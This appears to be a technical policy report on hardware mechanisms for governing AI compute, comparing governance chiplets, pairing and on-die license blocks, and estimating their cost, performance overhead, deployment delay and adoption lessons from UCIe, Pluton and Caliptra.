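*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) treats the chiplet vendor, the foundry and the company that assembles a multi-die package as potentially dishonest, and lists counterfeiting, substitution and overproduction among the threats. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) criticizes existing schemes with dedicated security chiplets for assuming that the assembler is honest. That assumption is unsafe for a governance chiplet when the regulated vendor or its contractor assembles the package.

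AuthenTree spreads authentication over several dies. A few chiplets belonging to the assembler first check one another and then jointly authenticate the rest. If a die fails the check, other chiplets repeat it along different routes to find out whether the die or the wiring is at fault. In an evaluation on five package designs, Tashdid and colleagues found that authentication took less than a microsecond and used as little as 0.48% of the area.

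These figures suggest that checking identities between dies need not add much overhead. But the scheme depends on the assembler's chiplets, so it suits a company worried about its suppliers much better than a regulator worried about the company. It also does not check genuine dies for malicious circuits.

### Start-up checks and continuing dependence

After a successful start-up check, the compute die no longer needs the chiplet. It can keep running if the chiplet fails or someone disconnects it, or if the operating license expires. An attacker therefore has to interfere with only one decision to use the accelerator until the next restart.

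A better design would make the compute die depend on the chiplet for as long as the die runs. The compute die could hold an allowance that falls as it works and that only the chiplet can renew. The off-switch paper uses a similar allowance, but an outside authority renews it. That allowance is zero at power-on, rises when a valid license arrives and falls by one with each authorized operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit it controls stops working.

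If the chiplet issued the renewals, an owner who removed it would have only the remaining allowance. A smaller allowance limits how much computation a cheating owner can do after removing the chiplet, but a brief fault in the chiplet can then interrupt an honest owner's training run.

Another approach is for the security hardware to supply something the accelerator cannot work without. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware, or the finely adjusted settings it needs, with a key that tampering would destroy. They doubt this would stop sophisticated attackers. If every accelerator uses the same firmware, an attacker needs only one decrypted copy to unlock all of them, and one employee of the manufacturer could leak it. An allowance avoids this problem if each renewal is valid for only one device and one request.

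The dependence could also be physical. The 2026 review *2.5D Root of Trust* argues against making the root of trust a chiplet, because an untrusted factory could compromise the chiplet and it can observe only what reaches it over the connections between dies. It favors an active interposer, which the compute dies must use for all communication with the rest of the system. Interposers can use older manufacturing processes, so a country could plausibly make them in a trusted domestic factory. Designers could also move some of the system's logic into the interposer, leaving the other dies incomplete without it.

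Someone with a stock of diverted dies would then have to design a replacement interposer. That is a serious obstacle for a smuggler, but a state with its own packaging industry would have to succeed only once, since a replacement that works for one die works for every die of the same model. A pairing scheme with a different key in each device avoids this weakness. The strongest arrangement would use an interposer or chiplet that both carries essential traffic and has to prove its identity repeatedly.

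### What pairing gives back to the vendor

All of these checks take effect through a gate on the compute die, the circuit that controls whether the arithmetic units can run. An attacker who disables the gate doesn't need the chiplet or its keys.

The chip vendor also designs the gate, the stored public key, the random number source and the circuit that checks signatures, and it surrounds them with proprietary circuits. If the vendor left in an undocumented test mode that skipped the pairing check, inspectors could scan the chiplet and find nothing wrong.

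Pairing therefore weakens one argument for a chiplet, that outsiders can audit it without trusting the accelerator's maker. Inspectors would still study only one chiplet, but they would also have to examine the pairing logic in each vendor's compute die.

This is less work than auditing a complete security system for every vendor. The off-switch paper cites a signature-checking circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and all vendors could use the same published design. Establishing that the rest of the die cannot bypass the block is harder, because that requires information about circuits the vendor wants to keep secret.

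If the compute die needs a trusted block anyway, it could reasonably hold the entire root of trust. For storing keys and checking licenses, a single on-die block is simpler than a chiplet plus a pairing block. A separate die is easier to justify if it has to do more than a small block can, or if rival governments insist on a common part that they can sample and scan.

### Who would have to cheat

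Pairing works best against people who handle the parts but don't design them. The answers in the table follow from the designs, assuming the keys stay secret and the gate works. The last column also assumes logic that lets the compute die run only with a current license.

| Who cheats, and how | Does pairing stop it? | Does on-die license logic stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An owner disconnects the chiplet | Yes, if the compute die depends on it continuously | There is no chiplet to disconnect |
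| A smuggler diverts bare compute dies | Yes, if unpaired dies stay locked | Yes, because every die carries the logic |
| An assembler fits an imitation chiplet | Yes, if the compute die accepts only certified chiplets | There is no chiplet to imitate |
| A foundry makes extra compute dies | Yes, unless it can also get extra chiplets | Yes, unless it can also get licenses |
| A chip designer builds in a bypass | No | No |
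| A state makes its own accelerators without the logic | No | No |

A chip designer can defeat either approach, so moving security logic onto the compute die does not remove the need to trust the vendor or inspect its work. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state helping to develop shared treaty hardware could also introduce subtle weaknesses to exploit later, and that these may be very hard to rule out.

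It is also optimistic to assume that the gate would work against a determined owner. Attackers with physical possession of a device have repeatedly defeated trusted hardware, both separate security chips and security features built into processors.

Even so, the number of devices matters. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing sensitive data may require compromising only one accelerator, whereas evading a licensing rule could mean modifying thousands or millions. If each accelerator has its own keys and must be physically modified separately, an attack that works in a laboratory may still be too slow or expensive to use on a whole data center. But if the attacker finds a flaw that software can exploit, the attack takes almost no time or money per device.

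### Thousands of security blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a design that is meant to make physical modification as laborious as possible. Instead of a single gate, it uses thousands of independent ones scattered across the compute die. Each controls a small but necessary function, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip.

Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the accelerator's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature before increasing its allowance. A license cannot work twice because the block generates a new number each time. The blocks in the main version hold no secret, since checking a signature requires only a public key, whereas the chiplet in a paired accelerator has to protect a private key.

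Each block's signature checker has about 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the other circuits add little. At that size, 10,000 blocks would take up only half a percent of an H100's transistors.

The blocks take up little area but make an attack considerably harder. In most computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weak point. Here an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions beside them, because a few faulty parts can spoil the whole computation. A separate chiplet with one gate on the compute die presents far fewer obstacles.

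The advantage depends on the blocks failing independently. If 10,000 blocks use the same circuit, they all share any mistake in its design. The paper therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

The version without cryptography is weak by modern cryptographic standards, but it could be a useful backup if someone broke the main algorithm. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each license reveals 50 of them. After about 100 licenses, enough for five years by the paper's estimate, at most 5,000 bits are known. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request. That leaves 2^25, or about 34 million, possible answers, and trying them all would take about a year with a one-second delay per attempt.

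The paper's main goal is to stop a well-funded private group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. It treats stopping an open attack by a state as a more ambitious goal. The proposed design has no test chip, so nobody has measured how long either attacker would need.

Scattering the blocks makes them much harder to audit. Outsiders could study the published design of one block, but they could not tell from it whether some computation avoided every block. The paper's remedy is to audit the physical layout of the whole chip and confirm that several blocks control each path. Auditors would also have to take apart and image a sample of finished chips. Nvidia might allow a trusted US agency to do this, but it seems very unlikely to show Chinese inspectors the complete layout of a new accelerator.

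Owners of isolated data centers may worry that the blocks have to send random numbers out of the building. The paper estimates about 10 kilobytes, but at 128 bits each, the numbers from 10,000 blocks would come to 160 kilobytes per accelerator at every renewal. An owner could not easily prove that they contained no hidden data.

A governance chiplet could reduce this problem if it worked together with the on-die blocks. The chiplet would obtain one license from the authority and issue separate renewals to the blocks inside the package, so only one request would have to leave the building. Removing the chiplet would leave thousands of circuits without an allowance. But the chiplet would hold a valuable signing key, and auditors would still need the compute die's full layout. On their own, the blocks would do little except permit or prevent use, and the paper leaves signed records of a chip's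 activity to future work.

### What the move to Pluton shows

PC makers have long had to choose between separate and built-in security hardware. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, stores keys and records which software a computer starts, and in many PCs it is a separate chip on the motherboard. Microsoft's Pluton security processor is instead on the same die as the main processor.

*HECTOR-V*, in which Nasahl, Schilling and colleagues present a processor design from Graz University of Technology, compares two ways to run trusted code. A separate security chip such as Google's Titan has its own processor and memory caches, so malicious software on the main processor cannot spy on it through shared parts. However, someone with physical access can reach and monitor the slow connection it communicates over. Running trusted code on the main processor, as Intel's SGX does, avoids the exposed connection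 but reintroduces the risk of spying through shared parts.

Pluton and Apple's Secure Enclave have a dedicated security processor on the main die. This keeps most of the isolation of a separate chip and makes the connection to the main processor faster and much harder to reach, but it makes the die somewhat larger. Nasahl and colleagues used the same arrangement for HECTOR-V and tested it with secure boot on a reprogrammable chip.

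That two large companies chose an on-die design is good evidence that an exposed connection weakens security. A governance chiplet's connection would be less vulnerable than a TPM's, because it would run for millimeters inside a package rather than across a motherboard, and the dies could encrypt what they sent. The example is less informative about diversion, because a PC can generally run without its TPM, whereas a paired accelerator would not start without its chiplet.

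Pluton undermines one possible argument for a chiplet, that security logic needs its own die to be isolated from the main processor. A dedicated core on a shared die can provide much of that isolation, but it cannot give a foreign inspector a separate part to examine.

### How the answer depends on the setting

The extra risk of a separate die looks manageable for domestic regulation, where a company that cheats has to hide the cheating. Pairing would prevent simple substitution, and packaging records would reveal missing dies. But if the government trusts its own chip vendors, an on-die block would be simpler and at least as secure.

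On-die logic has its clearest advantage in export control, where the hardware has to resist an owner who can tamper with it openly. A check only at start-up would be too weak, so if regulators used a chiplet, the compute die would have to depend on it throughout operation. Each device would also need its own keys and preferably many gates on the compute die. The exporting government can audit its own vendors privately, so it loses little by choosing a design that foreign buyers cannot inspect, although those buyers may refuse the product.

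The case for a separate die is strongest in a treaty between rival states, but the die would also face its most dangerous opponents there. The two sides would have to examine the common part and agree on access to the pairing logic. They would also have to agree on inspections at foundries and packaging plants, since a state could make accelerators with no governance hardware.

A paired chiplet in a tamper-evident enclosure could be enough if the treaty's only goal is to detect cheating. If the goal is also to restrain a state that has openly withdrawn, logic blocks embedded in the main die would probably take longer to defeat than a chiplet with a single gate. Negotiators should still assume that such a state would eventually unlock some accelerators, and should plan around how many it could modify each month.

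## Engineering estimates of fit, performance cost and delay

Pairing a compute die with a common governance chiplet works only if every vendor can fit the chiplet into its package and connect it. The obvious way to connect it is UCIe, the open standard for die-to-die links. Ten companies, including AMD, Google Cloud, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, started the UCIe Consortium in March 2022, according to *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* (Peddie, 2026). Nvidia and Alibaba later joined the board, and membership has passed 150. Many of the companies that would have to accept a common chiplet, including some in China, therefore already write connection standards together.

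### What UCIe standardizes and what it leaves open

UCIe's electrical layer fixes the signal levels, the data rates and the spacing of the metal bumps that join a die to its package. An adapter above that layer detects errors and resends damaged data. The UCIe Consortium (2025) allows the link to carry PCIe, CXL (a related standard that lets processors share memory) or a company's own streaming protocol, so two dies can both comply with UCIe and still be unable to exchange messages.

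The electrical rules also depend on the package type. The table gives figures from the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024). A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Package | Bump spacing | Reach of the link | Energy target per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100–130 micrometers | Under 25 mm | 0.5 picojoules |
| Advanced, with dies on an interposer | 25–55 micrometers | Under 2 mm | 0.25 picojoules |
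| 3D, with dies stacked | Ideally under 10 micrometers | Practically zero | Under 0.05 picojoules |

A die with bumps spaced for one type of package will not line up with the contacts of another. Since leading accelerators place their dies on an interposer, a regulator could require the chiplet version made for advanced packaging and accept that it would not fit every product. Each additional version would give inspectors another part to scan.

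Each UCIe link has a sideband, a slow channel separate from the main data wires that is used to set up and manage the link. A chiplet that only checks identity, firmware and licenses could do most of its work over the sideband. UCIe 2.0 added ways to discover which chiplets are in a package, start them, and collect their error reports and logs. It also allowed a port with a sideband and no main data wires, according to Electronic Design's *UCIe 3.0*.

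UCIe 3.0, published in August 2025, added a more useful feature called a "director chiplet". Debendra Das Sharma of Intel, who chairs the consortium, writes in *UCIe 3.0 Specification* that the director loads firmware from outside the package and passes it to the other chiplets. If the governance chiplet were the director, it could record which firmware it supplied to each die at start-up. It would still have to track later updates, which chiplets can also request over the main data wires.

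The same version added shared wires for overheating. An overheating chiplet can use one wire to slow every participating die to an agreed level, or another to cut the power. A governance chiplet could in principle use these wires to slow an accelerator whose license had expired. However, license enforcement needs dies that stop by default, and these dies slow down only when they receive the signal, so an owner could escape the restriction by cutting the wire.

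Several of these features fit AI accelerators poorly. UCIe 3.0's extension of the sideband's reach to 100 millimeters and the port without data wires are both only for standard packages. A vendor might place the governance chiplet beside the interposer instead of on it, but would then have to route wires between the two. The management features are also optional, according to the consortium's announcement on Business Wire, so vendors can leave them out.

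For security, UCIe 2.0 defined only access control. Version 4.0, released on November 12, 2026, adds trusted reporting of each chiplet's state and protects management messages in both directions against modification, according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*. These additions fill much of the gap that Vashistha and colleagues found in the first version. They should stop an attacker on the link from forging a report, but they would help less if a vendor had designed its compute die to report false figures.

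UCIe also does not determine who is liable for failures. BTW Media notes that the standard leaves package design and supplier responsibility outside its scope. Companies would normally settle liability by contract. But if the law required a chiplet from an outside supplier, a vendor whose accelerators failed could blame the chiplet, so the law would need to assign liability.

Vendors' compute dies may not have a UCIe port. Eddie Ramirez of the chip design company Arm wrote in *Chiplets Are Here* (2025) that most chiplet designs were still internal to one vendor. A company that designs every die in its package can connect them however it likes and has little reason to use an open link. Nvidia has a seat on UCIe's board but connects its GPUs to one another with its own NVLink. A law requiring a common chiplet would therefore also have to require a common port on the compute die, including the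 protocol and management functions behind it.

### Standards above the link

Ramirez argues that, besides links such as UCIe, chiplets from different companies need common ways to start up, share memory and report what they are doing. Arm's Chiplet System Architecture covers these needs and had more than 70 partners in 2025. That October, an Arm-led group contributed a vendor-neutral version, the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture, to the Open Compute Project (2025). Arm presents it as a response to industry demand for such a framework.

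The Open Compute Project's neutral version of Arm's chiplet architecture still seems unsettled. On a 2026 page, the design-software company Cadence says its chiplet platform follows Arm's architecture and expects it to align with the project's version "as it matures". The project has also accepted BoW 2.0, a competing die-to-die link, so even the industry body closest to a common architecture has not chosen just one link.

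Secure-IC, a Cadence company, offers a Chiplets System-in-Package Protection Profile for download. A protection profile lists the threats a type of product must resist and the security functions it must have, so independent laboratories can test different products against the same requirements. Regulators could build on this one, but they would have to add the accelerator's owner to the list of attackers.

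Chiplet security designs also tend to require more than adding one die. In the Rambus scheme described by Semiconductor Engineering, every chiplet other than the main security chiplet has its own smaller root of trust, which proves the chiplet's identity, checks its firmware and encrypts its messages. Without those smaller blocks, an attacker could compromise a weak die and use it to attack the others. A governance chiplet would need a matching block in each vendor's dies, as pairing already requires.

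The best sign that vendors could overcome these problems is Project Leapfrog, which aims to build an AI training platform from several companies' chiplets. The Korean company Rebellions supplies the accelerator, ADTechnology supplies a 64-core processor that uses Arm's designs, and UCIe links connect the package to memory and other devices. But these partners chose one another and planned the package together, whereas a governance chiplet would have to fit packages whose designers would rather not have it. The UCIe Consortium itself has written that many problems must be solved before companies can combine chiplets freely.

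A common die could probably fit most future accelerators if their vendors had to provide the port. Fitting it to existing designs without changing the compute die looks unrealistic.

### The cost of a chiplet on the management bus

A chiplet on the management bus would hardly slow the accelerator. In UCIe 3.0, an urgent sideband message takes at most 60 nanoseconds to travel from one die to the next, which is negligible for a start-up check or a monthly license renewal. The main costs are the silicon, attaching it and testing the finished package.

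Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, modeled these costs for processors in general. They estimate the cost of a package as

*C* = *C*(interposer) + the sum over all chiplets of (*C*(chiplet) + *C*(assembly)) / *Y*^*p*

where *Y* is the chance that one connection bonds correctly and *p* is the number of connections on that chiplet. The exponent is why a simple chiplet is so much cheaper to attach. If each connection succeeds 99.999% of the time, a chiplet with 1,000 connections bonds correctly 99% of the time, but one with 10,000 does so only about 90% of the time.

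For an accelerator, the formula probably understates the loss. When a bond fails, it counts only the failed chiplet as lost, but a bad joint in a finished package could also waste the compute dies and memory around it. Manufacturers can repair some faults and include spare connections, but packaging losses can be large, as with Huawei's loss of about one in four 910Cs.

Design costs favor a shared chiplet. Aghanoury and colleagues found that separate chiplets became cheaper than building security into each chip once a company had more than six variants of a design. If Nvidia, AMD and Google shared a chiplet, their combined designs would quickly pass that number. The threshold may not apply to accelerators, though, because the modeled chips start at only 20 square millimeters and the chiplet option's cost includes an interposer, which leading accelerators already have.

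The model also assumes that the manufacturer makes the security chiplet with an old 65-nanometer process and the other circuits with a 7-nanometer one. An older process is cheaper and produces fewer defective dies. It would also give governments more factories to choose from, and inspectors should find the chiplet's larger features easier to image.

Aghanoury and colleagues estimated the slowdown by simulating ordinary processor workloads and adding delays of two or eight clock cycles to certain instructions. When the delayed instructions were rare, the slowdown was small enough for a separate chiplet to be practical. They concluded that checks triggered by frequent events should stay on the main die. The simulation did not cover AI accelerators, but the same distinction should apply to them, because attestation and license renewal happen rarely, while data moves constantly between an accelerator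 and its memory.

### The cost of a chiplet on the data path

An interlock chiplet has to keep up with all the data entering or leaving the accelerator, and usually has to encrypt it as well. Encryption stops the owner from altering data on its way between two interlocks. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power this would take. They assumed AES-256, a standard encryption method, which needs roughly 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has changed the data takes about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so

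share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

For NVLink, 900 × 10^9 × 75 is 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, or about 3% of the total. The published PCIe line repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the correct figure of 128 gigabytes a second gives the stated 0.5%.

Sending the data through another die also uses power, equal to the number of bits per second times the energy per bit. Memory traffic of 3 terabytes a second is 2.4 × 10^13 bits a second. At UCIe's target of 0.25 picojoules per bit, one more link would use 6 watts.

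| Traffic on an H100 | Bytes per second | Share of computing power to encrypt it | Power for one more link |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 billion | 0.5% | 0.3 watts |
| NVLink | 900 billion | 3.4% | 1.8 watts |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 billion | 11.4% | 6 watts |

Moving the data therefore takes little power compared with processing it. Six watts is half a percent of the 1,200 watts that Nvidia's newer B200 can use. The link power would double in a standard package but would still be small.

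The encryption figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100's headline speed is for matrix multiplication, whereas encryption mostly substitutes and mixes bits, so the two kinds of operation are not really equivalent. An interlock would also have dedicated encryption circuits, which should need much less energy and area than general-purpose ones. Solid-state drives and network cards already contain such circuits, though they handle less traffic.

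Encryption is only part of what the interlock does, though. If the guarantee processor also rechecked samples of the accelerator's arithmetic, it would add about another half a percent at the size Petrie and Aarne prefer (1/192 of a Blackwell GPU).

These percentages also leave out delay. The H100 can already encrypt PCIe traffic for confidential computing, and Petrie and Aarne note that doing so adds latency, even though PCIe carries the least data of the three connections. The encryption method they chose can avoid some of that delay, because a device can prepare the scrambling pattern before the data arrives and then combine the two almost instantly. When they wrote, Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell GPUs might also be able to encrypt NVLink. If customers already use that encryption for their own security, an interlock that took it over would add little overhead.

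Memory traffic is harder to handle because one interlock chiplet could not sit close enough to every memory stack. An advanced UCIe link reaches less than 2 millimeters, and the stacks sit in different places around the compute dies, so each stack or group of stacks would probably need its own interlock. Each interlock would also need two fast connections, one to the compute die and one to the memory, and many bumps that all have to bond correctly.

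### Newer accelerators and a shared die

The share of an accelerator's computing power needed for encryption depends on the ratio of its bandwidth to its arithmetic speed. If a new accelerator doubles both, the share stays the same. If bandwidth grows faster, as it may in accelerators built for running large models, encryption takes a larger share.

UCIe 4.0 gives an idea of the bandwidth designers now want. Its standard link between compute dies and separate memory-controller chiplets can carry about 2.5 terabytes a second per millimeter of die edge. Peddie calculates that 10 millimeters of edge could in theory carry 25 terabytes a second. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of it would take 1.9 × 10^15 operations a second, nearly the entire capacity of an H100. To keep encryption at 11% of its capacity, the new accelerator would need more than eight times the H100's arithmetic capacity.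 An additional link at that bandwidth would use about 50 watts at 0.25 picojoules per bit.

The new memory link has an advantage for oversight because it creates a standard connection where an interlock could monitor the accelerator's memory. A memory-controller chiplet from an independent supplier might itself serve as the interlock. The supplier would then have to redesign the chiplet whenever memory speeds rose, a maintenance problem that data-path chiplets already have.

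UCIe 4.0 also has an optional power-saving mode that cuts the link's energy use by 30% to 80%. If that applied here, the 50 watts would fall to between 10 and 35. However, the mode requires the two dies to come from similar generations of manufacturing process, share voltage supplies and sit within about 5 millimeters of each other. A common die made with one process cannot closely match every vendor's compute die, and one made with a cheap 65-nanometer process would match none of the leading ones. Standardizing a data-path chiplet therefore conflicts with making it efficient. A chiplet on the management bus carries too little data for the link's energy use to matter.

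An interlock could do less work by authenticating only a random sample of the traffic. In Petrie and Aarne's version, every block of data carries what looks like a signature, but only some signatures are real and the owner cannot tell which. Checking one block in a hundred would cut the authentication work about a hundredfold. The owner would have a 99% chance of altering one block unnoticed, but only a 0.7% chance of altering 500. Sampling would catch someone smuggling a whole model through the link. It would probably miss a single false entry in an operation count, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock always check such records. Sampling also leaves the data unencrypted, which honest owners may not accept.

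### How much cost buyers would tolerate

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable extra cost would be 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% if there is high-level support. For a $10 billion data center, that is $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

Losing computing power raises costs because the owner has to buy more accelerators to do the same work. Losing 3.4% to NVLink encryption means buying 3.5% more accelerators, which is too much for a voluntary product but within the allowance for regulation. Losing 11.4% to memory encryption means buying almost 13% more. Encrypting all three connections would take about 15% of the H100's computing power and require 18% more accelerators. Even the most generous allowance would then have almost nothing left for the chiplets themselves.

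These figures suggest that a first version should monitor only the connections that leave the package. That would be enough for the operation-counting scheme, which depends on traffic between accelerators. An interlock on memory may still be feasible, because dedicated circuits could improve the figures considerably.

A management-bus chiplet should fit within an allowance of 1–2% of the accelerator's manufacturing cost if few packages fail. But if attaching it ruined one package in a hundred, that alone would use up at least half of the allowance.

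Reliability could be a bigger burden than either silicon or encryption. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If each accelerator had a governance chiplet that wrongly stopped it once every ten years, and each stop interrupted the whole run, there would be about 237 more interruptions over the same period, an increase of about half. To keep the increase below 1%, each chiplet would have to run for an average of about 500 years between false stops.

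Developers save their progress regularly, so an interruption does not ruin a training run, and software might eventually be able to work around the loss of one accelerator. Even so, a chiplet that controls whether the accelerator can run has to be far more reliable than one that only keeps records. This is another reason to give the compute die a generous allowance between renewals.

### How long deployment would take

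Petrie and Aarne divide the delay for hardware built into new accelerators into two parts. They think adding the changes to all leading designs might take one to four years. They then use Epoch AI's estimate that an older generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they started in December 2026, the delay would end between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

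That is later than Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030.

The second part of the delay depends mainly on how fast the stock of accelerators grows. Epoch AI found that the installed computing power of Nvidia accelerators was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If every new accelerator had a governance chiplet and nobody retired the old ones, the share of computing power without one after *t* years would be 1/2.3^*t*. This share would be about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would take 5.5 and 8 years to reach the same shares. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the faster growth can continue long after 2030, because data centers would use a significant fraction of all electricity.

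The remaining 11% could still be enough for large training runs, and a company or state that expected the rule could stockpile older accelerators before it took effect. Besides waiting for new accelerators, regulators would have to register the old ones or fit other devices to them.

If a vendor launched a new generation every year instead of every two years, a chiplet that missed one launch would have to wait only one year for the next. But development of successive generations overlaps, so a faster product cycle would not necessarily bring the first chiplets to market sooner. If a major change takes three years from design to rollout, as some sources told Petrie and Aarne, a chiplet that vendors agreed on today would still arrive in about three years. Displacement would speed up only if customers also bought more computing power each year. A faster cycle would also force the makers of a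 data-path chiplet to upgrade it more often.

The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years also assumes that manufacturers know what to build. The Institute for Progress's proposed program would take three years to produce a prototype. If manufacturers waited for it, the total would be 6.7 to 10.9 years, and a program that started now would finish between 2033 and 2037. Writing the standard, testing the part and agreeing on who may sign its firmware could add more time, though some of this work could happen at the same time.

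Experience with UCIe suggests that the slow end of the range is realistic for a voluntary standard. The consortium published version 1.1 in August 2023. Three years later, AMD (2026) announced support for it in some of its Versal RF chips, which customers can reconfigure. ServerNews, in *FPGA AMD Versal RF получат поддержку UCIe 1.1* (2026), gives their release date as the fourth quarter of 2027, more than four years after the standard was published. These chips are not AI accelerators, and AMD had no legal deadline. If UCIe 4.0's trusted reporting took as long to reach products, it would arrive in early 2031.

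Devices that fit existing servers avoid most of this delay. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt tamper-evident seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers within one to three years. They estimate that a larger outside program, including a modified network card and software to check workloads, would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Such devices could also cover old accelerators, but their security would be weaker.

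Vendors could also shorten the wait by adding a standard port and pairing logic to their compute dies before the governance chiplet is ready. This would use some die area, and they might choose the wrong port. But without that port, vendors would have to wait for another generation of compute dies before they could use a finished chiplet.

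## How Caliptra, the TPM and the Clipper chip were adopted or rejected

UCIe spread slowly even though its members wanted it, and a governance chiplet would require more of them than a connection standard does. Earlier attempts to put one security design into many companies' products are a better guide to what chipmakers and buyers will accept. CNAS and the flexHEG team both want to build on Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-center chips. The TPM, a security module, spread to most PCs over about two decades. The Clipper chip, which the US government designed so that investigators could decrypt telephone calls, was defunct within about three years.

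### How Caliptra identifies a chip's firmware

Caliptra is a circuit design with its own firmware, which a chipmaker builds into its processor. It contains a small processor core, circuits for cryptography, and a vault of keys that software can use but cannot read. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe firmware that runs in three stages, which fit into the start of the whole chip as follows:

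1. The boot ROM, whose code nobody can change after manufacture, checks the signatures on the rest of Caliptra's firmware and computes its hash.
2. The ROM starts a small loader, which starts the runtime firmware, the part that answers requests.
3. The surrounding chip hashes each piece of its own firmware before running it and sends the hash to Caliptra.
4. When someone requests an attestation, Caliptra signs the hashes it has stored.

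The signing keys depend on the firmware. At manufacture, the chipmaker burns a secret unique to the device into fuses, in scrambled form. Caliptra turns this into a device secret, *C*(device), and each stage then derives a new secret for the next:

*C*(loader) = mix(*C*(device), hash of the loader, security settings)

*C*(runtime) = mix(*C*(loader), hash of the runtime firmware)

The mixing function is one-way, so the runtime firmware cannot recover the loader's secret. The device derives a signing key from each secret, and each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's key. If someone alters one byte of the runtime firmware, the device will have a different runtime key and a certificate that records the new hash. An outsider can follow the certificates back to one signed by the manufacturer.

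CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, version 2.1, requires both the manufacturer and the owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. A chip can also store a fingerprint of the owner's key in fuses, and Caliptra will then refuse firmware that lacks that owner's signature. An owner who worries that someone copied the factory secret before delivery can add fresh random data, which changes all the later keys. The chip has room for only two such additions.

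In its original mode, now called passive mode, Caliptra records what the rest of the chip loads but does not control it. Version 2.0 added a larger "subsystem", which also checks the chip's other firmware and controls whether it can start.

In passive mode, the surrounding chip supplies the hashes in step 3, which leaves a gap for a regulator. The alliance's table of threats includes a chip that sends Caliptra false measurements, but it lists no countermeasure. A cloud company can reasonably trust its supplier not to do this. A regulator that did not trust the supplier would have to audit the chip's own start-up code as well as Caliptra.

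### How much silicon it uses

The CHIPS Alliance's specification (2024, since revised) gives Caliptra's size as about a quarter of a square millimeter in a modern manufacturing process. That is about 0.03% of the area of the H100's 814-square-millimeter die.

Logic gate counts lead to a similar conclusion. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, lists 1,640,145 gates in the complete subsystem, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a Microsoft presentation, breaks the count down by block. The largest block, an engine for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, has 521,368 gates, compared with 117,796 for the main processor core.

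Caliptra's logic has about 6.6 million transistors, assuming four per gate. Its 585 kilobytes of memory add about 29 million, assuming six per bit. The total is roughly 0.04% of the transistors in an H100.

Caliptra also uses little time and power. It starts and creates its keys in less than 200 milliseconds, then its processor sits idle until a request arrives. This supports the earlier estimate that a chiplet on the management bus would hardly slow an accelerator, but it can't be used to estimate how much an interlock would slow one.

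The area figure is also a poor guide to the cost of a separate die. A square die of 0.25 mm² would be 0.5 mm on each side, and a chiplet would need extra room for its link and power connections. For a function this small, attaching and testing the die could easily cost more than the logic.

### How four competitors came to share a design

Caliptra began with different requests from Microsoft and Google, which each wanted a root of trust in the chips they bought and in those they designed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, a late-2022 article that drew on conversations with engineers, AMD responded by trying to bring its customers together on one design. Otherwise, AMD would presumably have had to build and maintain a different security block for each large buyer.

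AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia presented Caliptra at the Open Compute Project's annual summit in October 2022. Executives from all four companies endorsed it in the Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust Into Every Chip*. That December, it joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, according to RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022).

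Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, attend its meetings or build it into a product, but the four founding companies control its direction. A committee of the four settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra*, a 2025 slide deck from the CHIPS Alliance. If each company has one vote, it takes two to block a decision. The committee also licenses the Caliptra trademark, so a company may alter the code under its open license but needs the committee's permission to sell the result as Caliptra.

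The founders reached agreement partly by leaving things out of the design. The specification calls the scope "deliberately minimalistic" and says this helps the industry align on the design and adopt it faster. The core does not handle firmware updates or recovery from failed updates. The project also leaves physical protection, factory integration, post-manufacture testing and certification to each chipmaker. SemiAnalysis quotes Hemaprabhu Jayanna of AMD: "Caliptra is not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". In the same article, Bryan Kelly of Microsoft warns that good security technologies become weaker as people add other useful things to them.

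This restraint has since loosened. The alliance released the version 1.0 specification in March 2024 and version 2.0, with the subsystem, in July 2025. In October 2025 the CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 circuit design, which adds key management for encrypted storage drives. Microsoft and Google developed that part with Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and the alliance lists engineers from Micron among the contributors. The four drive makers compete with one another. Version 2.2 adds a way to load firmware over USB.

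The members agreed to extend a shared security design once it existed, but each extension was something that chipmakers or their customers wanted for their own products. Persuading the members to accept a meter or an operating license would be much harder.
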